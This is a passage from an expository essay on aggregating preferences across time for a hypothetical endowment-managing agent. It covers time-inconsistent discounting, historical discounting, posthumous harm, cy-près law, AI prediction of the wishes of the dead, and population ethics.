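| | Owen | Ruth | Average |
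| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Valued this year | −1.50 | +2.34 | +0.42 |
| Valued next year | −3.00 | +2.60 | −0.20 |

This year the wing has an average value of 0.42, which is more than the fee, so the agent hires the architect. Next year it resets the weights, finds that the wing has an average value of −0.20 and cancels it. Owen and Ruth have each lost 0.3 units for no benefit, so both would have been better off if the agent had done nothing.

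### Games between successive decision-makers

The standard reply is that a sensible agent would foresee this. Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, studied a person who discounts future pleasures by how far away they are and reconsiders his spending plan as time passes. Unless he discounts at a constant rate, he will generally abandon the plan. Strotz sees nothing "patently irrational" in this conflict, and thinks it would be irrational to follow an old plan merely because it was once best. This supports resetting, but Strotz adds that a rational person must take the conflict into account, and that someone who fails to notice it will typically become a spendthrift.

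Strotz describes two ways a person can respond to knowing that he will disobey some of his own plans. He can precommit by removing his later options or arranging a penalty for using them, as Odysseus did when he had his crew tie him to the mast. Or he can choose only among the plans he will follow, treating his future disobedience as a constraint, like a limited budget.

The endowment's agent could precommit by signing a building contract under which cancelling would leave Owen and Ruth each 0.3 units worse off next year. Building would then score −0.20 and cancelling −0.30, so the agent would build. If it cannot precommit, it realises that it would cancel the wing, so it never hires the architect. It avoids wasting the fee but gives up a project worth 0.12 on average after the fee. Precommitment works by binding the people who decide next year, so an agent that relies on it has partly gone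 back to the view that the weights agreed at the start still bind.

The same reasoning applies when the later decision-makers are different people. Phelps and Pollak (1968), in *On second-best national saving and game-equilibrium growth*, treated saving as a game between generations. Gonzalez, Lazkano and Smulders (2017) explain the form of discounting they used with two numbers, β and δ. The discount factor is βδ between the current period and the next, and δ between each later period and the one after it. If β is 0.5 and δ is 0.9, utility in successive periods counts for 1, 0.45, 0.405 and so on. Each generation gives its own utility much more weight than the next generation's, but weighs the next generation and the one after it almost equally. It therefore wants the next generation to save more than that generation will want to.

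Arrow later revived this approach with a moral interpretation. He assumed that generations recognise a duty to treat all generations equally but don't feel compelled to sacrifice themselves completely to it. In the outcome of the game, the generations in effect discount the entire future exponentially. The oil example has a similar result. Each generation extracts a sixth of what remains, so the field shrinks as it would under a single owner with a constant discount factor of five-sixths, although no citizen has that factor.

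Foresight doesn't change how fast the oil runs out in this example. Suppose a generation expects every successor to extract a fixed share of whatever remains. If it leaves 1% more oil, every later extraction will be 1% larger, whatever that share is. With logarithmic utility, a 1% increase adds the same utility at any level of extraction. So the generation's best choice doesn't depend on its successors' share, and it extracts a sixth, just as it would if it naively expected them to follow its plan.

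The generations could do better through a conditional agreement. Each would extract 11.5% as long as all its predecessors had done so, and a sixth otherwise. A generation that broke the agreement would then do worse by its own standard than one that kept it. But this works only if the series of generations has no known end, because the last one would have no successor to punish it. The threat is also rather weak, because after a breach the next generation would gain by persuading everyone to restart the agreement. If people expect that, the threat may not deter anyone.

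Conflicts between generations don't always lead to overspending. In an example with overlapping generations, Gonzalez and colleagues find that β can be greater than 1. An earlier planner may then think its successor will save too much and give too little to the old.

### Resetting every N years

Pitis thinks there is a strong case against using dynamic consistency to set long-term policy, because preferences change and people should not be bound by their ancestors' wishes. One alternative is to choose the single repeated action that does best when all dates count equally. In the work-and-play example, this means building every year, which scores 3.00. But holding one festival first would score 3.20 and, as Pitis notes, would hurt nobody, since later decision-makers care only about their own year onwards.

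An agent that discounts the future cares little about distant years, and the compromise Pitis looks for relies on this. If the agent holds one festival and then builds for 30 years, it has already scored 3.09, whatever happens afterwards. Building for 25 years would be enough to pass 3.00. The first decision-maker therefore gets most of what it wants without controlling the far future.

Under N-step commitment, the agent adjusts each person's weight by their discount factor for N years, as it would if the original weights were binding, and then resets all the weights. In the work-and-play example, it holds a festival every N years and builds in between. The next table shows this policy's total value as seen from the first year.

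| Years between resets | Value to the first decision-maker |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 2.78 |
| 10 | 3.04 |
| 19 | 3.15 |
| No reset | 3.20 |

With N set at 19, this is close to Jefferson's proposal, and the first decision-maker loses less than 2% of the value it would get from binding its successors forever. One of Madison's objections also applies. He warned that if laws expired on a fixed date, property that depended on them would lose value as the date approached, and people would work less steadily. The endowment's agent would have a similar problem with any project that ran past a reset. With N at 10, Owen's weight relative to Ruth's falls to about 0.005 by the last year of the cycle, then returns to 1 the next year. The agent would probably then abandon whatever it had just begun for Ruth. Whoever sets the weights is also still a dictator until the next reset.

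### Letting earlier weights fade

Pitis prefers a more gradual rule, called historical discounting. After each year, the agent updates the weight yᵢ that it stores for person *i*:

new yᵢ = η × (yᵢγᵢ/γ) + (1 − η) × wᵢ

In the first term, γᵢ is the person's discount factor, γ is the aggregate's, and yᵢγᵢ/γ is the weight that the person would have next year if the existing weights were binding. In the second term, wᵢ is the weight that the person would get if the agent started afresh, and it can change from one generation to the next. The number η sets how much the past weights count, from 0, where the agent resets the weights every year, to 1, where the original weights bind forever.

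Let Owen and Ruth each have a fresh weight of 1, and let γ be 0.9, the higher of their two discount factors. Ruth's weight then stays at 1. With η at 0.8, Owen's weight after one year is 0.8 × (0.5/0.9) + 0.2 = 0.64. The agent holds a festival whenever Owen's weight is above 0.6, because a festival is worth 0.5 to Owen and a year of building is worth 0.3 to Ruth.

| η | Owen's weight after 1 year | After 2 years | Eventually | What the agent does |
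| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Festival every year |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.69 | Festival every year |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.36 | Two festivals, then builds |
| 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.11 | One festival, then builds |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0 | One festival, then builds |

The rules in the last two rows produce the same plan but treat Owen very differently if circumstances change. When the original weights bind, a festival in year 10 has to be worth about 107 to him before the agent will hold it. With η at 0.95, it has to be worth only about 2.8. Owen's early impatience still counts against him, but he never loses all his influence. Nor does the agent forget everything in a single year, as it does under N-step commitment.

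### A test with changing preferences

Pitis also tested historical discounting in a case where preferences change. The agent starts by weighting work and play equally, as before. Over the first ten years, the weight on play shifts steadily to a new objective, occasional play. This shift represents people gradually realising that they enjoy a festival once in a while. The new objective has a discount factor of 0.9 and gives a reward of 0.5 for playing, but only if the agent has not played in the previous nine years.

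For each value of η, Pitis reports the plan the agent chooses and what that plan is worth to the first decision-maker. The last column gives the same kind of calculation for the decision-maker in year 10, when the change in preferences is complete.

| η | Plan | Value to the first decision-maker | Value to the decision-maker in year 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Play for 5 years, then every 10 years | 2.635 | 3.201 |
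| 0.5 | Play for 3 years, then every 10 years | 2.932 | 3.249 |
| 0.9 | Play once, work for 14 years, then play every 10 years | 3.105 | 3.181 |
| 0.95 | Play once, work for 23 years, then play every 10 years | 3.163 | 3.070 |
| 0.98 | Play once, work for 50 years, then play every 10 years | 3.198 | 3.004 |
| 1 | Play once, then always work | 3.200 | 3.000 |

With η at 0.9, the first decision-maker gets 97% of the most it could get, and the agent still moves to the new preferences eventually. The first decision-maker loses so little because the later festivals are far in the future. It loses only about 0.06 when the agent holds a festival in year 15 instead of building.

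Raising η from 0.5 to 0.98 makes the first decision-maker better off by 0.27 but the one in year 10 worse off by about 0.25. If the agent starts work in 2027, preferences will have changed completely by 2037, but with η at 0.98 the residents won't get a festival until 2078. High values of η look attractive partly because Pitis measures only the first decision-maker's losses.

The people of year 10 also do better when earlier decision-makers are bound a little than when everyone has full freedom. With η at 0, their predecessors hold festivals up to year 4, so the next one that counts as occasional cannot come before year 14. With η at 0.5, the early festivals stop two years sooner, and the next one comes in year 12.

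### Choosing how fast the past fades

These results come from a single example with two actions and a state that never changes, and Pitis leaves investigating historical discounting in more detail to future work. The example shows that the rule can work, but it shows little about how well the rule would work when the agent's actions, such as spending an endowment or extracting oil, have lasting effects.

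The theory does not determine η, and small differences in it matter a great deal. Each year the surviving share of the original weights is multiplied by η, and individual discount factors reduce it further. Through η alone, the share halves in under 7 years if η is 0.9 and in 34 years if η is 0.98. One way to choose η would be to borrow Jefferson's idea and let past decisions fade as the people who made them die. On his figures, half the adults alive at any time are dead after 18 years and 8 months, which gives an η of about 0.96. But this would be the wrong basis for choosing η if old weights lose their authority because people have changed their minds, which they can do long before they die.

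The results also depend on γ, which sets the size of the old weights when the agent mixes them with the fresh ones. In the original work-and-play example, if γ is the highest individual factor, the agent starts building after one festival only if η is above 0.9. If the agent instead chooses γ so that the weights always add up to 1, an η above 0.875 is enough. A designer would have to justify the choice of both γ and η.

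Pitis describes historical discounting as "almost" dynamically consistent and Pareto efficient. The claim of Pareto efficiency fits the work-and-play example, but not every decision. Suppose η is 0.9 and γ is 0.9, so that Owen's weight falls from 1 to 0.6 after a year, whereas dynamic consistency would require 0.56. The agent considers a project that next year will be worth −10 to Owen and +5.8 to Ruth. Valued this year, the project scores (0.5 × −10) + (0.9 × 5.8) = +0.22, so the agent is willing to make preparations that take 0.1 units from each of them. Next year the project scores (0.6 × −10) + 5.8 = −0.2, and the agent drops it. Both of them have lost 0.1 units for nothing, as they lost out with the architect.

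For any η below 1, someone could construct a project like this, unless the agent foresees its own change of mind and never begins. But the range of such projects is narrower than with a yearly reset. With η at 0.9, the agent would have finished the library wing, because Owen's loss of 3, multiplied by 0.6, is smaller than Ruth's gain of 2.6. Whether the remaining inconsistency is acceptable depends on how often the agent faces close decisions and how much it must spend before it can reconsider them.

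Historical discounting also applies the same η to everything in the past, so Owen's impatience in 2027, the agent's promise to Ruth, and the founder's wish to support the library would all lose influence at the same rate, apart from any difference in discount factors. Owen may be glad to see his old impatience fade, but Ruth could reasonably say that a promise should last until the agent keeps it or she releases the agent, and the founder cannot renew or withdraw her wish.

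## Whether the dead have interests that a decision can still serve

Before the agent chooses how fast the founder's wish should fade, it needs to know whether the wish has any weight of its own. She died in 1987, forty years before the agent started work. Suppose the agent must spend this year's money on either the library, as her deed asks, or a swimming pool. The difference in value between the two plans is

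V(library) − V(pool) = w[U(library) − U(pool)] + D

Here, w is the founder's welfare weight, U is her lifetime utility, and D is the weighted sum of everyone else's gains and losses.

If her lifetime utility depends only on what she experienced, it is the same under both plans, so the first term is zero whatever her weight w, just as past consumption drops out of Millner and Heal's rankings. But if her life went better or worse depending on what the town does with her money, the term is not zero, and the agent has to choose w. Axioms that make the dead irrelevant don't settle this. The condition in *Independence of the Existence of the Dead*, for example, covers only people whose lifetime utility is the same under both options.

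The answer therefore depends on what makes a life go well. Heathwood (2025) points out in *Posthumous Harm* that two of the three main theories of well-being allow events after death to be bad for a person. Hedonism does not, because it counts only pleasure and pain. Desire theories hold that it is bad for people when what they want fails to happen, so closing the library early can be bad for the founder, who wanted the town to support it. Objective list theories hold that some things are good or bad for people regardless of their attitudes to them. If false belief is one of the bad things, and the founder died believing that the library would last a century, then closing it early is bad for her because it makes that belief false.

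### Epicurus and the need for experience

Epicurus argued in his *Letter to Menoeceus*, around 300 BCE, that death is nothing to us. He reasoned that good and evil require awareness, which death removes, and that a dead person no longer exists to be harmed. He was writing about death itself, but Heathwood explains that both points also apply to events after death. If an event can be bad for someone only by changing what they experience, closing the library cannot be bad for the founder. And if something can be bad for a person only while that person exists, nothing can be bad for her in 2027.

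The philosopher James Stacey Taylor argued against the possibility of posthumous harm in 2012, partly by defending hedonism. A hedonist can still say that the founder's death was bad for her because it deprived her of later pleasures, but nothing that happens to the library after her death can add to that loss.

The view that only experience matters has awkward implications for the living. Thomas Nagel described a man whose friends betray him, ridicule him behind his back and despise him while treating him politely. He never finds out and never suffers for it. On this view, none of this is a misfortune for him. Robert Nozick imagined a machine that gives people floating in a tank the experience of writing a great novel or making a friend. Many people think a real life would be better than a life in the machine, even if the two felt the same.

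Some philosophers, including Ernest Partridge, find harm to the dead so implausible that they conclude unfelt harm must be impossible too. The intuition that the betrayed man is harmed is probably stronger, since most people would want to avoid his life for their own sake, even if they would never discover the truth. But it doesn't answer Epicurus's other point, because the betrayed man exists when his friends ridicule him.

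### Harm to the person who was alive

David Boonin's *Dead Wrong* (2019) argues from the possibility of unfelt harm that acts after people's deaths can harm them. Timmerman's review of the book sets out the opening steps. If an act can harm a person without their feeling it, then frustrating people's desires can harm them. Since people have desires about what happens after they die, an act after their death can harm them too. *Posthumous Harm and Changing Desires* (Asker 2024) includes Boonin's example of a woman who wants her husband to scatter her ashes on her favourite mountain, but he flushes them down the toilet.

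A critic could reply that betrayal is bad for Nagel's man whether or not he wants loyalty, so his case shows nothing about desires. This reply would not help Taylor much, because people can also betray and ridicule the dead. It would matter more in the founder's case, because neither plan damages her reputation and her claim on the money rests mainly on what she wanted.

Not every desire seems to affect how well a person's life goes. Derek Parfit imagined feeling sympathy for a sick stranger and strongly wanting him to recover. The stranger later recovers without Parfit's knowledge, and it is hard to believe this improves Parfit's life. Parfit suggested counting only desires about one's own life. Heathwood mentions another possible limit, which is to count only a person's aims, the things she has done something to bring about. The founder's wish passes that test, because she gave the town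 her money and wrote a deed. It fails a stricter test from Mark Overvold, who excluded every event that can happen when the person no longer exists.

It is also unclear when the harm occurs. If it occurs in 2027, the founder is no longer there to suffer it. If she suffered it before she died, a decision in 2027 seems to have an effect more than forty years earlier. George Pitcher posed the problem in *The Misfortunes of the Dead* (1984), asking, "How is it possible for so much dust to be wronged?" Franchitti quotes the line in *I Owe It to Her*.

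Pitcher answers that the victim is the person who was once alive, as Hauskeller (2017) explains. Philosophy Now's *Are There Duties To The Dead* quotes his rough definition, on which something harms a person if it goes against a desire or interest important to them. In the 1970s, Joel Feinberg held that the true victims are a person's interests, which can outlast her. In *Harm to Others* (1984), he rejected this view because it treated each interest as if it were a little person, and concluded, like Pitcher, that the victim is the person who was once alive.

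Defenders of this answer deny that it involves causes working backwards. Heathwood gives the example of Mia, who smokes a cigarette and announces that it is her last. If she smokes another in five years, it will turn out that today's cigarette was not her last, but the past will not have changed. Likewise, if the agent builds the pool, it will turn out that the founder's wish in 1987 was one the town would not fulfil.

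Taylor accepts that later events can make statements about the past true or false, but he thinks Pitcher's defenders still have to show that harm works this way. Heathwood replies that the defenders need only one further premise, that having a desire which will go unfulfilled is bad for a person while she has it. That premise is the weak point, because the founder may have been entirely content with her plans in 1987, and it is odd to say that they were already going badly for her.

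The date of the harm also matters if the agent discounts. Suppose it applies a common discount factor of 0.97 a year from 1987, so that a unit of utility for a resident in 2027 has a weight of 0.30. A unit of the founder's loss has a weight of 1 if the loss falls in 1987, more than three times the resident's, and the same weight as the resident's if it falls in 2027. Discounting doesn't reduce the weight of her wish relative to the interests of the living in either case, so an agent that wants to give her wish less relative weight as time passes needs some other reason.

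### Wishes that people give up

The founder no longer wants anything, and people often ignore wishes that nobody holds any more. Richard Brandt imagined that his son, at six, wanted to ride a roller coaster when he turned fifty. Brandt thought this wish hardly mattered in planning the son's life. If a wish stops counting when the person no longer has it, the founder's wishes stopped counting when she died.

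One reply is that people want many things only on condition that they go on wanting them. The boy may want the ride only if he still wants it at fifty, whereas the founder cannot have meant the library to keep the money only while she still wanted it to. But living people can have unconditional desires too. The young Parfit wanted to become a poet whether or not he would still want to when he grew up. Asker, drawing on Parfit and Krister Bykvist, adds the case of a Buddhist who wants to remain one in old age even if she stops wanting to. If she later converts to Christianity, it is hard to believe that frustrating her earlier wish harms her.

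Boonin accepts that it does, but he distinguishes between a person's whole life and what remains of it. The old Christian's whole life contains a frustrated desire, but the rest of her life goes better if she can practise her new religion. Asker objects that this distinction fails for a man who unconditionally wants one poem at his funeral, changes his mind after careful thought, and dies wanting another. He has no remaining life by the time of the funeral, so only his whole life can be considered, and either poem would satisfy one of his desires and frustrate the other. If the two desires were equally strong, his family would have no reason to prefer either poem, yet it seems clear that they should read the one he chose last.

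Asker solves this by finding harm only where the person did not abandon the desire before the time came to fulfil it. A person abandons a desire by changing her mind, not by dying. The founder's wish therefore still counts, but a wish she crossed out of an earlier draft does not. Parfit held that abandoned desires give us no reason to act. Luper argues in *Past Desires and the Dead* that it takes an equivocation to infer from this that posthumous events don't matter either.

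Heathwood has doubts about drawing the line at a change of mind. If Brandt's son lost his wish because he hit his head, ignoring that wish on his fiftieth birthday would still seem fine. But by then the son has other wishes for the day, and these can replace the old one. The founder has no later wishes that compete with the deed, so her case is closer to that of the man who died after choosing his second poem.

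Douglas Portmore raises a different objection. If the man had kept switching between the two poems, it would be arbitrary to favour the one he happened to want when he died. Asker replies that defenders of posthumous harm can restrict their claim to stable, long-standing desires. This may be enough to show that some posthumous harm exists, but it gives the agent no guidance when the founder's letters show that she wavered.

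In *Desire, Time, and Ethical Weight*, Bostrom would weight desires by how long people held them. In his example, two people live for two hours each and care only about the colour of a wall that someone else will paint long after they are dead. One wants yellow the whole time, while the other wants blue for the first hour and green for the second. If each minute of wanting counts equally, yellow scores 120 and blue and green score 60 each, so the second person's abandoned wish for blue counts as much as the later wish for green.

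Bostrom argues that giving weight only to a person's most recent desire would conflict with special relativity. Which of a distant person's desires is the most recent can depend on how fast the observer is moving, so someone could escape an obligation by travelling fast enough. This objection has little force in the founder's case, because all her wishes are in the agent's past regardless of how anyone moves.

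Bostrom also considers a sailor who wanted a burial at sea all his life until his last week, when he asked for a grave beside his wife. If the two wishes differ only in how long he held them, Bostrom accepts that the burial at sea should take priority, but he notes that real cases are rarely like that. The later wish may be better informed, or the sailor may have always wanted a fitting end and only realized late what that was.

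It is harder to decide what to do when past wishes conflict with those of the living. Rønnow-Rasmussen's *Preference-utilitarianism and Past Preferences* gives the example of Tom, who has inherited his parents' house and doesn't mind whether he sells it. His sister once strongly opposed a sale but now mildly favours one. If only the strength of a preference matters, Tom should keep the house against her present wish, because her earlier wish was stronger. Rønnow-Rasmussen also imagines a choice between a world of contented beings and an uninhabited world that contains everything its former inhabitants wanted. On the same view, we should choose the uninhabited world if those past preferences were strong enough.

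### Three ways to count a dead stakeholder

The agent could give the founder's interests no weight. It would still treat her deed as evidence of the town's needs and obey it where the law requires, but it would build the pool if that were better for everyone else. This follows if Epicurus was right. It might also appeal to someone who thinks posthumous harm is real but belongs entirely to the past. People seem to care less about their own past suffering than about their future suffering. Parfit suggested that a patient would rather have had ten hours of painful surgery yesterday than face one hour tomorrow. But an agent that gives harms equal weight whenever they occur can't use this reasoning, and it is unclear whether the reasoning applies to frustrated desires.

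A second possibility is that the weight of a dead person's wishes fades over time. Suppose the founder's wish is worth 10 units a year at her death and 3% less each year after that, and residents would get 2 more units a year from the pool than from the library.

| Years since the founder's death | Her weight | Value of following her wish | What the agent funds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 10 | Library |
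| 40 (the year 2027) | 0.30 | 3.0 | Library |
| 50 | 0.22 | 2.2 | Library |
| 53 | 0.199 | 1.99 | Pool |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.5 | Pool |

The result depends heavily on the yearly factor. If it were 0.96, the agent would already prefer the pool in 2027, because the founder's weight would have fallen to 0.195.

A fading weight also keeps the wishes of the dead from overwhelming the interests of the living. Suppose one person died each year and left a wish with an initial weight of 1. If the weights never faded, they would add up to 100 after a century and keep growing. If each weight were multiplied by 0.97 every year, the total would never exceed about 33, though that is still a lot of influence for people who cannot adapt to new circumstances.

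It is harder to say why the weight should fade. If Pitcher is right, the victim is the woman who wrote the deed, and her interest in the library is as strong a century after her death as on the day before it. The 3% might be the chance each year that circumstances change so much that her wish no longer applies. In that case, an agent that could find out whether the wish still applied should give it full weight or none. Or 0.97 might be the founder's own discount factor, if she cared less about distant years. A designer could check that against the deed, which might show that she cared more about them.

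The third way treats respect for the dead as a rule that benefits the living. Ruth wants the town to honor her wishes after she dies, and she will be less confident that it will if she sees the agent ignore the founder's. Bostrom similarly argues that overriding the sailor's last wish sets a precedent that most people would dislike. Suppose Ruth is thinking of leaving the town a house that would be worth 30 units to later residents. If building the pool creates a 10% chance that she changes her mind, the expected loss is 3 units, more than the 2 units that residents would gain this year.

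This approach avoids the dispute about whether the dead can suffer harm. It also explains why the agent should follow some wishes more strictly than others, because Ruth may want a town that keeps promises about libraries but not one that enforces a donor's prejudices. Its weakness is that it gives the agent no reason to follow a wish if nobody would ever know it had been ignored. Many people think breaking a secret deathbed promise wrongs the person who died, and the interests of other donors do not explain why.

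The founder may have a claim that doesn't rest on harm. Heathwood notes that ignoring a dead person's wishes might break a promise or violate a property right without making the person's life worse, and Partridge accepts that people can wrong the dead while denying that they can harm them. If the town accepted the founder's money on the condition that it would support the library, it made her something close to a promise. Part of Epicurus's argument still applies, because anyone who thinks a person must exist to be harmed may also think a person must exist to be wronged by a broken promise. But the agent can assess this claim more easily, by asking what the town agreed to rather than estimating a dead woman's utility.

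### Legal limits on the wishes of the dead

Freedom of testation, the right to decide who receives one's property after death, is broad in England and the United States but has limits. In most American states, a surviving spouse can claim part of an estate regardless of the will, and French law reserves a share for children.

The rule against perpetuities limits how far into the future a person can control private property. The traditional rule voids a future interest unless it is certain to take effect, if at all, no later than 21 years after the death of someone alive when the interest was created. If that person is a newborn who lives to 90, the limit is 111 years. Many American states have relaxed or abolished the rule. Where it applies, it is a cutoff, so an interest has either full legal force or none.

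Charitable trusts are an exception, because they can last indefinitely. Under a doctrine called cy-près, from the French for "as near as possible", a court can redirect a trust's money to a similar charitable purpose if the original one becomes impossible or impracticable. In *Jackson v. Phillips* (1867), a Massachusetts court considered a bequest for ending slavery in the United States, which the Thirteenth Amendment had abolished after the donor's death. The court directed the money towards helping people who had been enslaved.

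The traditional doctrine does not allow a court to redirect money just because it would do more good elsewhere. Beryl Buck, who died in 1975, left a fortune for charitable purposes in Marin County, a wealthy part of California. It grew to several hundred million dollars, and the foundation in charge asked to spend some of it in poorer counties nearby, but a court refused in 1986. By the same standard, the endowment's agent could not build a pool just because residents would prefer one, though it might get permission if nobody used the library any more.

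Legislators could support all of these laws for the sake of living donors, heirs and charities, so the laws don't show that the dead have interests. Feinberg observed in 1974 that the law rarely treats the dead as having interests that defamation can injure. Cy-près shows how to respect a wish without following its exact words, by asking what the donor was trying to achieve.

### Predicting what the dead would want

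Answering that question about the founder means predicting what she would have thought of circumstances she never saw, and people have started to use AI for similar purposes. In May 2025, when an Arizona court sentenced the man who killed Christopher Pelkey in a road-rage shooting, Pelkey's family played a video in which an AI-generated likeness of Pelkey addressed the court and expressed forgiveness. His sister wrote the words based on what she believed he would have wanted to say, although she was not ready to forgive the man herself. The video was evidence of her beliefs about her brother, and the realistic face and voice may have made it more persuasive without adding to that evidence.

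Other proposals would have a model produce the content as well. Earp and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, suggest training a language model on a patient's own writings and records to predict which treatments the patient would choose if unable to decide. Relatives often make these predictions now. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers*, a 2006 review of studies by Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, found that they correctly predicted patients' treatment preferences 68% of the time.

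Researchers could calculate that figure because the patients in those studies could state their own preferences. Nobody can check a prediction about the founder in the same way. A developer could train a model on her letters up to 1980 and test it on what she wrote over the next seven years, to get some idea of how well it captured her views. But the test would provide little evidence of its accuracy on questions that arose after 1987. The model might also fill gaps in the letters with opinions common in the rest of its training data, and those answers would sound just as confident.

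Even an accurate prediction may not identify an interest that the agent can serve. Boonin's and Pitcher's arguments are about desires that a person actually had. If the founder never thought about whether a library should lend laptops, she had no desire about laptops that building a room for them could fulfil or frustrate. Similarly, if the agent predicts that she would have come to prefer the pool by now, that doesn't mean she changed her mind. A prediction is more useful when it helps to interpret a wish she did have. If her letters suggest that she wanted poorer residents to have access to books they could not afford, that is some evidence that laptops fall within the purpose of her gift.

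## How to count future people who cannot speak and may never exist

The agent has some evidence of what the founder wanted, because she left letters and a deed, but it has nothing from the residents of 2150. Its decisions will also affect which people live there, how many there are, and what they want. It therefore can't just add them to the list of stakeholders and estimate their preferences.

### Different plans create different people

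Suppose the agent can either spend most of the endowment over the next thirty years or save it. Spending it would pay for festivals, where some people would meet partners they would never have met otherwise. Couples who would have met anyway may conceive a month later, from a different egg and sperm, and so have a different child. These differences spread as the children grow up and have children themselves. By 2150, the town may not contain anyone who would have existed under the other plan.

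Parfit called this the non-identity problem. Say a thousand people live in the town in 2150 under either plan, with a lifetime utility of 50 each if the agent spends and 60 each if it saves. If the agent spends, nobody in 2150 can complain that saving would have made them better off, because they would not have been born if it had saved. The Pareto principle doesn't help, since it compares how the same people fare under two options. Parfit still thought that when two outcomes contain the same number of people, the one whose people are worse off is worse.

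Two simple conditions lead to the same conclusion. *What Forms for Incomplete Population Ethics Does Social Expected Multi-Utility Permit?* (Lederman, Tarsney and Spears, 2024) includes both among its basic axioms. They are the stronger Pareto principle for futures that contain the same people, and anonymity, under which two futures are equally good if they contain the same number of people and the same pattern of utilities, whoever those people are. Suppose there is a third possible future, in which the people who would exist if the agent saved have only 50 each. By anonymity, it is exactly as good as the future in which the agent spends. By the Pareto principle, it is worse than the future in which the agent saves, so saving is better than spending.

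Lederman and colleagues expect economists to accept these axioms but acknowledge that some philosophers may not. Someone who thinks one outcome can be worse than another only if it is worse for somebody has to reject anonymity. This is a serious drawback, because an agent with this view would have no reason to save for people living in 2150, as long as those people's lives were worth living.

### More people or better lives

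Neither anonymity nor Harsanyi's theorem, which assumes a fixed population, helps compare futures with different numbers of people. Someone who exists in only one of two futures has no utility in the other, so the weighted sum for that other future is missing that person's term.

With a fixed population, average utility rises whenever total utility does, so an agent doesn't have to choose between them. The two can conflict once the number of people varies. Suppose the agent is planning a settlement on an empty island, leaving aside everyone who lives elsewhere. The last two columns use the critical-level rule from the view that all dates count alike. This rule subtracts a fixed amount from each person's utility before adding.

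| Settlement | People | Utility each | Total | Average | Critical level 20 | Critical level 35 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Roomy | 10 | 60 | 600 | 60 | 400 | 250 |
| Full | 15 | 50 | 750 | 50 | 450 | 225 |
| Crowded | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1 | −19,000 | −34,000 |

Full ranks above Roomy by total but below it by average. Under a critical-level rule, Full ranks higher if the level is below 30 and lower if it is above 30.

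Each rule has a well-known drawback. The total ranks Crowded first although life there is barely worth living, a result Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. A critical level of 20 avoids this result, but it ranks creating ten miserable people above creating a hundred people whose lives are worth living. Adding ten people with a utility of −20 changes the sum by −400, while adding a hundred with a utility of 15 changes it by −500. Averaging can produce the same ranking, and it also makes the agent's decision depend on how well people lived in the distant past.

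A designer who can't decide on a critical level could use a range of levels and count one future as better only if it does at least as well at every level in the range and better at some. With a range from 20 to 35, Roomy and Full are both better than Crowded, but neither Roomy nor Full is better than the other, and they aren't equally good. This fits the view that the critical level is vague. The agent still has to build something, and under this ranking it may build either Roomy or Full.

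Lederman and colleagues argue against such gaps. Suppose everybody who might exist would have the same utility. One coin toss creates Sam, Leo and Nina on heads and Sam alone on tails. A second creates Sam and Leo on heads and Sam and Nina on tails. Sam is certain to exist under either toss, and Leo and Nina each have an even chance, so the tosses seem equally good. If Sam's life would go slightly better under the first toss, that toss is better. An axiom called negative dominance holds that one lottery can be better than another only if at least one of its possible outcomes is at least as good as one of the other's. So a group of three, or Sam alone, must be at least as good as a group of two. Together with the other axioms, negative dominance reduces the range to a single critical level.

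A defender of the range can reject this axiom. With the small improvement to Sam's life, the first toss has a higher expected value at every critical level in the range. It is therefore better however we settle the vagueness, even though the ranking of the separate outcomes depends on how we settle it. This reply seems reasonable, but it means accepting that one lottery can be better than another even if none of its outcomes is at least as good as any of the other's.

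### People who might exist

The agent rarely knows who will exist under a plan, but it may be able to estimate probabilities. If utilities enter the critical-level rule directly, the expected value of a plan is

V = Σ πᵢ(uᵢ − α)

where πᵢ is the probability that person *i* will exist, uᵢ is that person's expected lifetime utility if they do, and α is the critical level. The sum includes everyone who might exist, so the agent doesn't need a fixed list of those who will.

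Spears and Zuber (2021), in *Foundations of Utilitarianism under Risk and Variable Population*, give three new justifications for this family of rules. One starts from the idea that larger chances of existence should go to people who would have better lives. Say Leo would have a utility of 60 and Nina 40, and one of them can have a 50% chance of existing while the other has a 25% chance. With a critical level of 20, giving Leo the larger chance scores (0.5 × 40) + (0.25 × 20) = 25, and giving it to Nina scores 20. Spears and Zuber prove that the whole family follows from this idea and some basic axioms. The proof doesn't assume the Pareto principle for lotteries, which egalitarians reject, or that people unaffected by a choice are irrelevant to it.

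These rules are neutral about risks to population size. Ten billion people are as good as an even chance of five or fifteen billion with the same quality of life. The rules also rank a coin toss that creates either two people or nobody equally with one that creates exactly one person either way. A rival rule that is sensitive to inequality, based on work by Marc Fleurbaey, ranks the second toss higher because it carries no chance that nobody will exist. Someone who thinks extinction is especially bad, beyond the loss of the individual lives, may find that rule more attractive.

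### Infinitely many generations

So far the number of people has been finite. If the endowment had no end date, the agent would have to compare infinite streams of utility, and adding them up might not help. Let each generation's utility be 0 or 1, and consider two streams:

A: 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …
B: 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, …

The second generation is better off in B, and every other generation has the same utility in both. But both sums are infinite.

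Two axioms seem reasonable for such cases:

- **Strong Pareto:** if no generation has less in one stream than in another, and at least one has more, the first stream is better.
- **Finite anonymity:** swapping the utilities of two generations leaves a stream exactly as good as before, and so does any finite number of swaps.

The limit to finitely many swaps is essential. A and B each contain infinitely many 1s and infinitely many 0s, so an infinite rearrangement turns one into the other. If such rearrangements made no difference, A and B would be equally good, which contradicts strong Pareto.

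In 2003 Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved that the conflict remains even with finite anonymity if the agent wants to give every stream a numerical score. No scoring function satisfies both axioms, even if every utility is 0 or 1 and the score can jump when utilities change slightly.

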